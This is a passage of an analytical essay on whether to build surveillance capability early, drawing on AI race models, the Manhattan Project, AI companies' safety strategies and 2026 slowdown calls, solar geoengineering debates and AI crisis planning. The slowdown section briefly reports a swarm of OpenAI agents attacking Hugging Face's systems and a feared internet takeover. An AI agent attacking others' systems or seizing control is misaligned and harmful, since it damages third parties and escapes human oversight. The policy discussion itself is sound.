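More teams raise the risk because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins. When two teams know nothing, a team that cuts its safety from 1 to 0.99 raises its chance of winning by half a percentage point but raises the risk of disaster by the same amount, so the cut isn't worthwhile. With five teams, the same cut raises its chance of winning just as much but adds only a fifth of a point of risk, so each team keeps cutting until its safety falls to 0.4.

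Information raises the risk because it gives some teams a reason to gamble. A team that learns it is weak can win only by taking risks, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind has to cut precautions. A leader that learns it is far ahead can be careful, but in this example close races add more risk than easy wins remove.

Neither result always holds. If capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own level, adding teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that gambled. When capability matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. Less enmity always reduces the danger. Halving it in the table's riskiest case, with five fully informed teams, lowers the risk from 67 to 45 per cent.

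An early surveillance project that becomes public may add a competitor and also show rivals how far behind they are. But one country's surveillance system doesn't stop another country from building its own, whereas the model ends when one team succeeds, so it leaves out the copying that Bostrom worried about. It also has no teams that are careful by nature. Every team cares about the same outcomes, and how careful the leader is depends on its lead and on how much its rivals dread losing. Real builders may have better intentions, but under pressure, how careful they can be may depend largely on their rivals.

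### The Manhattan Project and the German bomb

The Manhattan Project shows how hard it is to know what a rival is doing. In June 1942, Arthur Compton, who led the American atomic laboratory in Chicago, warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had no intelligence about the German work. He assumed that German physicists knew as much as the Americans, which was roughly true. But at about that time, Germany was deciding not to make the bomb a priority. Its experts thought that the effort would be immense and that nobody else was likely to succeed either.

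If each side had known how little Germany was doing and how much the Americans were, the Americans might have felt less hurried and the Germans might have tried harder. Bernstein and Cassidy describe how German scientists in Allied custody, who had believed they were far ahead, reacted with disbelief to the news of Hiroshima.

The Allies learned gradually that Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German program was not making progress, partly because there was no sign of the industrial plants it would have needed. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that Germany was unlikely to use an atomic weapon, but he would not treat this as final while contrary reports remained unexplained. By June, Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, was describing the race with Germany to members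 of Congress in the past tense. In November, the scientific head of a mission that searched captured German laboratories concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not likely to have one soon. The Allies confirmed this in the spring of 1945.

Groves's caution was hard to argue with, because nobody can prove that a secret project doesn't exist. Wellerstein adds that the uncertainty was convenient, since the thought of a German bomb could justify almost anything. A builder who justifies a project by the threat of a worse one elsewhere can use the same reasoning as long as any doubt remains.

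By then the project had other purposes. The Polish physicist Rotblat says in *Rotblat Account* that Groves remarked over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies. Rotblat left at the end of that year, when it became clear that Germany had given up on building a bomb, and Wellerstein writes that he was the only scientist at Los Alamos to do so. When Rotblat later asked others why they had stayed, they most often said they were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. But he thought most scientists were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

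### The Soviet response

The American project did not create Soviet interest in the bomb. In *David Holloway's Interview* (Nuclear Museum, 2018), Holloway, a leading historian of the Soviet program, says two Soviet physicists had calculated by 1941 that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of uranium. A British report showing that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow through a spy that October, but the government did nothing with it at first. German troops were advancing on the capital, and the head of the secret police suspected a trick.

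The Americans' secrecy about their nuclear work gave it away. According to a 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, the physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new work on nuclear physics and correctly guessed the reason. He wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet program. Stalin ordered a small one that September, after further intelligence had arrived, including reports of German work.

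The Soviet bomb project was still small in early 1945, with perhaps a thousand people. After the United States destroyed Hiroshima that August, Stalin turned it into a crash program. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and by 1951 the program involved more than 600,000 people, many of them prisoners and most of them working in mining and construction.

Proof, knowledge and fear all contributed to the Soviet bomb project. After Hiroshima, Soviet scientists knew that a bomb would work. They had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and they could read the Smyth Report, the US government's published account. Stalin did not expect a war soon, but Holloway thinks he feared that the United States would use its monopoly to dictate the postwar settlement. According to a Wilson Center article, Stalin wanted the bomb mainly as a sign of great-power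 status. If that is right, reassurance about American intentions would not have stopped him.

The United States also tried to control the supply of uranium and thorium, and in December 1945 Groves claimed that it held about 90 per cent of the world's total. The Soviet Union didn't know at first where it would find enough uranium, but its search teams soon discovered large deposits in eastern Germany. Controlling a scarce material can slow imitators, but it also gives them a reason to look for more.

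It is hard to say how much the American project changed the outcome. Bostrom, relying on Holloway's book, writes that the Soviet Union would have succeeded within another year or two even without spies. But that estimate is for a world in which the United States still bombed Hiroshima. Without an American bomb, the Soviet project might have stayed small for years, though Britain had also decided in 1941 to build a bomb, and that bomb might have prompted the Soviets to expand their project instead.

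All this is evidence about imitation and provocation, but it is weak evidence about preemption, because the Manhattan Project was a crisis project. It began in wartime, and the United States used the bombs as soon as they were ready. It also could not have displaced a German project, since Hitler could not have used the American bomb instead of building his own. At best it could have deterred him. A project begun in calm might leave time to reassure or negotiate with rivals before they panic, but it would also give them more time to discover and copy it.

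### AI companies founded to be careful

Some of the leading AI companies began with reasoning close to the preemption argument. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They founded OpenAI with others that December. In 2021 a group of former OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei, founded Anthropic with a stronger emphasis on safety, and in 2023 Musk founded another rival, xAI. Each group had its own reasons, but together they drew Google into a race with several competitors.

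In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's founding argument that, by building carefully, "we could reduce the overall risk from AI" compared with a world without the company. He calls the method a "Race to the Top", in which other companies could adopt the safety techniques Anthropic published and would have to match its practices to attract good staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice.

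Critics say the careful companies have sped up the race. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry in September 2026. According to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build models that can improve themselves.

Amodei replies that his strategy is to set an example for the industry, not to finish a safe system before less careful developers finish a dangerous one. He concedes part of the charge, writing that a company has more influence on the others when it leads, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall, and says the company has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. His account of the recruits is plausible evidence that some safety practices spread. It doesn't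 show that this effect is larger than the acceleration, and neither he nor his critics can check by observing a world without Anthropic.

Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, uses a numerical example to show that the dispute depends on how likely a rival is to rush anyway. In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50 per cent if your country rushes to build superintelligent AI first, 60 per cent if a rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. Rushing first therefore lowers the risk by 10 points if the rival would have rushed anyway, but raises it by 40 points if the rival would have held back. Leaving aside who ends up in power, rushing lowers the risk only if the chance that the rival will rush is above 80 per cent. Carlsmith warns that expecting a race can be self-fulfilling, because a country that assumes its rival will race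 gives the rival a reason to do so.

The competitive pressure that Amodei relies on may be missing in surveillance. Engineers who object to one AI company can join another, and customers can change supplier. But people can't easily change which government watches them, so if a foreign agency copied a surveillance system without its safeguards, few people would leave for a country with a more careful agency.

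### The calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called on companies to improve AI more slowly, because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. Altman and Musk quickly agreed with him. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called this a rare moment of agreement between the major AI companies, but noted that other forces were still pushing them to go faster.

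Amodei then announced that Anthropic itself had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (reproduced on the forum LessWrong in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called the delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader can give up part of its lead for safety, but a small lead doesn't allow much.

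Lifland (2026) welcomed the essay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. But he estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue, though he thought this figure slightly too low. Amodei also proposed a rule that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. Lifland estimated that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

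Amodei and Lifland disagree more deeply about how to treat a rival abroad. Amodei wants the United States to try to coordinate with China on safety, but he rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume research only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and would then go as slowly as the United States could without losing.

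## Preparing for an emergency without building the full system

In the preemption argument, the alternative to a surveillance system built early is one built in a panic. But a government can also prepare for an emergency with much smaller steps, such as paying for research, writing plans or controlling a few dangerous materials. If one of these would make a crisis project nearly as unlikely, or nearly as safe, as the full system would, there is little reason to build the full system early.

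### Steps short of a standby system

| Step | What exists before the emergency | What it gains | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Knowledge of which designs work and how they fail | Officials can avoid the worst designs | Others can use the results, and the researchers may become a lobby |
| A plan | Draft laws, assigned duties and a design that nobody has built | A crisis project can start from a better design | Officials may start one more readily, or leave out the safeguards |
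| Narrow measures | Controls on a few materials, machines or workplaces | Immediate protection against some threats | False confidence, and controls that spread to other purposes |
| A standby system | Complete equipment that runs far below full power | Protection within hours or days | A later ruler can turn it on everyone |

Bostrom thinks it might be prudent to begin with partial solutions in the fields where black balls seem most likely to appear. His main example is biotechnology. Suppliers could check their customers more carefully, and laboratories could check the backgrounds of people who do certain kinds of work. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a DNA synthesis machine. Better air filters and earlier detection of outbreaks would also help, and they require almost no surveillance. These measures affect thousands of laboratories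 instead of billions of people, and a tyrant would gain little from a list of DNA customers.

Bostrom warns that such measures cover only some threats and may work only for a while. They would be useless against a weapon that anyone could make from glass and batteries. But even temporary protection can be valuable. A dangerous new technique may at first require special equipment and training, so for several years only people in certain laboratories can use it. Screening those people would give governments time to prepare something more lasting.

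Narrow measures can also make a crisis project less likely by preventing the attack that would have prompted it, though this fails if the attack is of a kind they don't cover. A government that controlled DNA synthesis but lost a city to a different kind of weapon would want a new system as badly as if it had done nothing.

Unlike an early system, a plan aims to improve the crisis project instead of preventing it. In the first case of the earlier model, the risk of tyranny was 6 per cent without an early system and 4.3 per cent with one. Suppose that officials only write a plan, and that this lowers the chance of a crisis project ending in tyranny from 20 to 15 per cent. The risk then falls to 4.5 per cent, almost as low as with an early system, and there is no working system for a ruler to seize in the meantime. The plan is clearly better if a standby system would leave staff and equipment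 for a later crisis project to use, which raised the model's result to 5.5 per cent. But if having a plan makes officials readier to act, so that the chance of a crisis project rises from 30 to 40 per cent, the risk returns to 6 per cent.

These numbers, like the earlier ones, are invented. Officials may keep the plan but drop its safeguards, as Hayden and Cheney did with the NSA's plan for tracing telephone contacts.

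### Acting early and acting late

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a general form of this problem. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Someone who builds a surveillance system early has to guess which threat it will face, but waiting until the threat is known may leave no time to build it.

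How much a plan helps depends on how much warning there is. Suppose a full system takes six years to build from nothing and two years from a finished design. If the warning is three weeks, only a standby system will be ready. If it is ten years, even a government without a plan has time to build the full system. If it is between two and six years, the government needs the plan to finish in time.

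This weakens the case for building a standby system to preempt a crisis project. When the warning is very short, a standby system is necessary for protection, but there is no time for a crisis project anyway. When there is time for a crisis project, there may also be time to build a system from a good plan. A standby system still has one advantage, because officials who want the quickest adequate tool are more likely to use a working system than a plan for building one.

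### The case for research on cooling the planet

Scientists and philosophers have debated a similar choice about solar geoengineering for two decades. The best-known method would use aircraft to spread tiny particles, such as sulphates, in the upper atmosphere to reflect some sunlight back into space, as happens after a large volcanic eruption. This would cool the planet quickly and fairly cheaply, but it would leave the carbon dioxide in the air, and aircraft would have to keep replacing the particles as they fell.

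The philosopher Gardiner (2010) traces the current debate to an August 2006 article by Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist and Nobel laureate, in *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?* Crutzen wrote that cutting emissions was "by far the preferred way" to deal with climate change, but that efforts so far had been "grossly unsuccessful". Global carbon emissions had risen by almost 30 per cent between 1990 and 2005. He called the hope that the world would now act decisively "a pious wish", and wanted scientists to study sulphate particles in case the world ever needed them.

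In 2010 David Keith, Edward Parson and Granger Morgan argued in *Nature* that research on climate engineering was urgent. *Ethical Aspects of Climate Engineering* (Betz and Cacean 2012), a study for the German research ministry, cites them among those who argue that research could prevent hasty use. Without it, a government facing a sudden climate disaster might start spraying with little idea of the side effects, which could include drought in some regions and damage to the ozone layer. Research might show that a method was too dangerous, or at least identify its least harmful form. The argument resembles Bostrom's, with careful research in place of the early project and rushed deployment in place of the crisis project.

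Supporters also doubt that ignorance would keep solar geoengineering out of use. Legal Planet's *arguments over solar geoengineering research* (2021) lists as one reason for research that it is practically impossible to ensure nobody ever uses the technique. *The Need for Climate Engineering Research*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, called for a coordinated government program to begin "with deliberate speed" and guide this work in the public interest.

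A hasty start would be especially dangerous because it might be very hard to reverse. The particles offset the warming from carbon dioxide without removing the carbon dioxide. If governments sprayed for decades while emissions continued and then stopped, temperatures would rise within a few years by the amount the particles had prevented. Gardiner notes that this could be 2 to 6 degrees Celsius under the proposal he discusses, and that such a rapid rise would probably be worse than the original warming. Governments might therefore have to continue geoengineering to avoid a new emergency, whereas emergency powers may last because officials want to keep them.

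### The "arm the future" argument

Gardiner reconstructs the reasoning that he finds in Crutzen and others as the "arm the future" argument. It has nine steps:

1. Cutting emissions is by far the best way to address climate change.
2. Countries have made little progress on this in the past fifteen years or so.
3. There is little reason to expect that to change soon.
4. If it doesn't change, people may one day, probably at least fifty years from now, have to choose between a climate catastrophe and geoengineering.
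5. Both options are bad.
6. Geoengineering is less bad.
7. People who are forced to choose should therefore choose geoengineering.
8. They will not be able to choose it unless serious research starts soon.
9. Serious research should therefore start now.

Gardiner accepts that this looks like the right kind of argument, because its supporters admit that geoengineering is bad and offer a weighty reason to consider it anyway. But he thinks it leaves out most of the options. The emergency has not arrived, so people can still ask how to prevent it. They could pay for a "Manhattan Project" to produce very cheap clean energy, which might succeed even if every attempt to regulate emissions failed. They could also help future people in other ways, for example with a reserve of solar panels for emergency use or an international program for climate refugees. Gardiner doesn't prove that any of these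 would do more good than research on geoengineering, but he does show that the argument lacks that comparison.

The preemption argument has the same gap. A choice between a careful surveillance system and a reckless one leaves out vaccines, air filters, laboratory controls, and laws that would make the reckless system harder to start.

Gardiner also objects that the argument assumes that doing research does not affect the chance of the emergency. If research leads politicians to put off cutting emissions, it could help cause the disaster that is supposed to justify it. He adds that large projects tend to continue once begun, because people want to justify what they have spent and the new institutions promote their own work, so the best time to stop a project may be before it starts.

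His next objection is about responsibility. In the fourth step, "we" may face a terrible choice, but the people facing it will mostly belong to a later generation, and they will face it because the present one failed to act. Gardiner thinks preparing for an emergency is morally different from preparing for one that your own wrongdoing will cause. People who put others in danger owe them more than a bad means of escape. They might owe a very large compensation fund, or have to accept greater risks themselves, perhaps by trying geoengineering in their own lifetimes.

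Gardiner uses the example of a family that expects climate change to bring chaos to show what is wrong with taking your own failure for granted. Fighting for survival would be less bad than starving, and the family cannot fight unless it prepares. By the logic of the argument, the parents should take their children out of school and train them for combat. Gardiner thinks that doing so now would evade responsibility, because the family could still work to prevent the chaos.

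This objection applies less directly to surveillance. The citizens of a democracy do not cause a terrorist to release a pathogen, so they admit no guilt by preparing for the attack. But their own government would carry out a crisis project. Someone who assumes that the government's panic is inevitable, and spends years designing a system to satisfy it, could have spent that time strengthening the courts and laws that might restrain the government. An individual engineer can fairly answer that one person has little influence over a government's behaviour, but a legislature or a security agency cannot fairly claim to have so little.

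Gardiner also finds it odd to assume that every better climate policy is politically hopeless while expecting governments to carry out a moderate research program and nothing more. The preemption argument also has trouble keeping its assumptions about officials consistent.

### Which premises do the work

In *The case for climate engineering research*, the philosopher Gregor Betz (2011) tried to find out which objections would defeat the case for research. He set out to make the argument's assumptions explicit "without ascertaining or denying them". His analysis shows what supporters and critics have to establish, but it doesn't settle whether research should go ahead.

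In their later study, Betz and Cacean found that the usual case for immediate research depends on three contested claims:

- The technique should be ready for use at some time in the future.
- The harmful side effects of the research are negligible compared with the benefit of having the technique ready.
- There is no better way to have it ready in time.

This justification fails if any one of the three claims is false. Its supporters must also assume that the research is likely to succeed. Betz and Cacean observed that most of the debate was about whether having the technique ready is desirable, and that hardly anyone had examined whether there were better alternatives to starting at once. One of the few arguments about alternatives is that today's research may be wasted, because an intervention fifty years from now would rely on technology that doesn't exist yet.

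Supporters who only want to prevent hasty use do not have to claim that the technique should ever be ready, but they do have to show that the research does little harm and that nothing else would prevent hasty use equally well. Betz and Cacean call the last claim "pre-emption". The obvious alternative is an international moratorium, which the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a United Nations treaty, recommended in 2010. Critics reply that a moratorium might be ineffective and that research could continue in secret.

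Betz and Cacean also saw no obvious reason why research should prevent haste. Research would prevent it if people currently underestimate the dangers and studies reveal them. But if studies showed the technique was safer than people had thought, governments might use it sooner. Research on surveillance could also have either effect. A study showing that a monitoring system produced thousands of false alarms for every plotter would discourage officials from buying it, while a successful trial would help them ask for money.

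If the preemption argument's five premises, as reconstructed from Bostrom's passage, are true, then an early system lowers the risk compared with doing nothing. But they do not establish that it lowers the risk more than a plan, a narrow measure or a better law would, so a person could accept all five and still have no reason to build the system.

Comparing worst cases does not settle the matter either. Betz and Cacean reconstruct a common principle for decisions in which nobody knows the probabilities: choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Supporters of geoengineering use this principle by pointing to a climate catastrophe, while critics use it to argue against geoengineering, which in the worst case would make the catastrophe even worse. With surveillance, the worst result of waiting is the devastation of civilization and that of building is a tyranny that never ends,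 so people can use the principle to decide only if they already agree about which is worse.

### Whether the lesser evil is still a wrong

Gardiner's deepest objection is that choosing the less bad option may still leave a serious moral stain. He takes his example from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which the Nazis make a mother choose which of her two children will live. If she refuses, both will die. She saves her son and kills herself years later. Many readers think she did nothing wrong and should not have felt guilty. Others think her choice was defensible but still marred her life. Gardiner calls such a choice a "marring evil".

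Geoengineering might be a marring evil because it could harm people who would otherwise have been safe. If it prevented floods in one country by causing drought in another, the people who ordered it would themselves have harmed the drought's victims, even if the total harm was smaller. Gardiner is tentative about this and says a full argument would need a much larger project. He is more confident that needlessly putting other people in such a position is a serious wrong.

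Svoboda (2015), in *Geoengineering, Agent-Regret, and the Lesser of Two Evils Argument*, gave two reasons to doubt that a climate emergency would be a true moral dilemma, in which everything a person could do would be wrong. First, many philosophers hold that people can only have a duty to do what is possible, and in a true dilemma it is impossible to do what you ought. Second, even if there is an exception for people who create their own dilemmas, such as someone who promises to be in two places at once, it may not apply here, because the people who fail to cut emissions may not be the same people who later face the emergency.

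Svoboda preferred to say that people in an emergency ought to take the best option and regret it. He imagined a "Satisfied Geoengineer" who supports spraying as the best available choice and therefore sees nothing troubling about it. This person may have made the right decision, but ignores the failures that led to the emergency and the people the spraying will hurt. Svoboda's view keeps what is most plausible on both sides, since people who accept it can decide what to do and still have reason to be uneasy about doing it.

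Freiman (2022), in *Picking Our Poison*, defended the lesser evil more firmly. He argued that if people must choose between catastrophe and a less harmful form of geoengineering, they ought to geoengineer. He added that researchers who tried to win support for better policies, but foresaw that they would fail, seem blameless for preparing a backup plan. He also quoted the philosopher Christopher Preston, who thought that the moral damage came from the emissions, and that geoengineering might even be a serious attempt to make amends.

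These defences are convincing when someone already faces the choice. But Freiman's conclusion is conditional, and it corresponds to the seventh step of the "arm the future" argument. It is no reason to believe that the choice will come, or that research is the best way to prepare for it. A frightened government might be right to use a careful surveillance system instead of a brutal one, even if building either was a mistake.

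### Whether research weakens other efforts

Researchers have partly tested the fear that work on geoengineering will make people care less about cutting emissions. Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz reported in 2016 on an experiment in which more than 650 people in Germany could spend money on carbon offsets. Those who had learned about reflective particles in the upper atmosphere paid for more offsets than the others. The researchers thought they did so because they saw the technique as a threat.

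In 2015 Kahan and colleagues published a study of 3,000 people, half in the United States and half in England. People who first read about geoengineering were less divided along cultural lines over whether to believe climate science. This suggests that some people resist the science because they dislike the usual remedies, and become more open to it when they hear of a different one.

A 2017 study by Campbell-Arvai and colleagues found evidence of the opposite effect, although it dealt with removing carbon dioxide from the air rather than reflecting sunlight. In a survey of 984 American adults, learning about some of these methods made climate change seem less threatening, which indirectly reduced support for policies to cut emissions. People may react differently to the two technologies because carbon removal sounds like a cure, while spraying particles into the sky sounds dangerous.

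None of these experiments tested governments or oil companies, which have more to gain from delay than members of the public do. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), which models the effect on investment, finds that using geoengineering can crowd out research on carbon removal by holding down the price of carbon. In its baseline calibration, there is less of this research than there would be without geoengineering until carbon dioxide reaches 706 parts per million, compared with roughly 430 today. If the model includes a risk that geoengineering will suddenly stop, carbon removal research recovers strongly, because only carbon removal can eliminate the accumulated danger. These results are about using geoengineering, so they are only indirect evidence about the effects of studying it.

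Countries might also cut emissions faster to avoid geoengineering. Freiman cites work suggesting that the threat of one country acting alone could push others into a stronger climate agreement, but he thinks the outcome is unclear. *Climate Engineering Responses to Climate Emergencies* (2009), an early report on what research would be needed, judged the relationship too complex to say whether encouraging research would discourage emission cuts. The later experiments make a large effect on public opinion unlikely, but they don't settle whether politicians would use the research as an excuse to cut emissions less.

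The German result is only mildly encouraging for those who want to study surveillance. People may work harder to avoid needing a technology that frightens them, but only if they hear about the research, and security agencies do much of their research in secret.

### Public money, private ventures and bans

By 2025, research on cooling the planet had attracted public money, private competition and legal bans. That May, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced about £57 million for 21 projects, including up to five small outdoor experiments. The agency required an environmental assessment and public consultation before any outdoor work could begin. In one experiment, a balloon would carry tiny samples of mineral dust into the upper atmosphere and bring them back without releasing them.

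In October 2025 Stardust, an Israeli-American company developing its own reflective particles, announced $60 million of new investment. This brought its total to about $75 million, roughly as much as the entire British program. Stardust hopes to sell its technology to governments. A much smaller American company, Make Sunsets, had been releasing balloons filled with sulphur dioxide and selling "cooling credits". The US Environmental Protection Agency demanded information about its activities in April 2025.

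Some American states banned the practice altogether, Tennessee in 2024 and Florida and Louisiana in 2025. In Florida, anyone who releases substances to change the weather, the temperature or the amount of sunlight faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $100,000. Such a law prevents small outdoor experiments as well as large deployments, but it has no force in other countries, where a government could still start a deployment in an emergency.

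These events give little support to the idea that careful public work keeps private developers out, since Stardust raised its money five months after the British announcement. But public research can still help, because a frightened government with its own scientists can check a company's claims about side effects instead of relying on the seller.

Large projects can also stop after they have begun, contrary to Gardiner's fear. Harvard University spent years preparing an experiment that would have released a small amount of material from a balloon. Opponents, including the Sámi Council, which represents Indigenous people in northern Europe, objected to a planned test flight in Sweden. Harvard ended the project in March 2024 without releasing any material. Opponents objected before many staff or customers depended on the project, so the case also fits Gardiner's advice to object early.

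### Preparing for AI emergencies

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue that governments should collect a wide range of possible AI crises and ask what they would have to be able to do in each, rather than rely on predicting which crisis will come. Pandemic influenza topped the British government's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the government's preparations did not anticipate a disease like COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread.

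The scenarios fall into four groups: loss of control over an AI system, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each scenario, a rater asks whether a capability would be relevant, whether officials could improvise it in time and whether anything else could replace it. The rater then scores how well it would work and how much harm it would do to others. A government that worries about abuse can use these scores to select only capabilities that require money and effort from the state but don't endanger anyone else.

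In a small trial, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and judged that all but one of the 13 would need preparation. In some scenarios where people lose control of an AI system, 12 of the 13 had no substitute, so a government that had prepared only half of them might be little better off than one that had prepared none. The researchers present these numbers only as an illustration of their method. Their most practical suggestions are inexpensive and would give a future ruler little new power. Governments could decide in advance which institution will lead in each kind of crisis, and check whether it has working contacts with AI companies and foreign regulators.

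The method identifies what a government should be able to do, but not when it should pay for a capability it may never need. That decision is the hardest part for a surveillance system. Mengesha and colleagues deliberately left it out and call the omission a real limit.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) go further and call on governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work around the world. Governments would monitor the specialised chips that advanced AI requires and agree in advance on how to enforce a halt. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers human extinction a likely result of current AI development. They favour an eventual halt that might last for decades, but argue that people who disagree should still want a halt to be possible.

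The Off Switch is the closest of these proposals to Bostrom's standby capability, since governments would build it before deciding to use it fully. It is narrower because it would mainly monitor data centres instead of citizens. Barnett and Scher concede that it carries some risk of authoritarian abuse, which they hope to reduce through careful design and enforcement by several countries. They rate the risk of a lasting bad regime as medium under their plan and high under an American national project to build advanced AI first.

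Enforcement by several countries resembles a split key. Rival governments may be better keyholders than colleagues in one capital because they have reasons to distrust each other's requests, but that distrust could prevent them from building the switch at all. The scheme would also become more intrusive if developers learned to build dangerous systems with fewer chips. Inspectors who began with a few hundred large data centres would then have to watch much smaller ones, and eventually perhaps computers in offices and homes.
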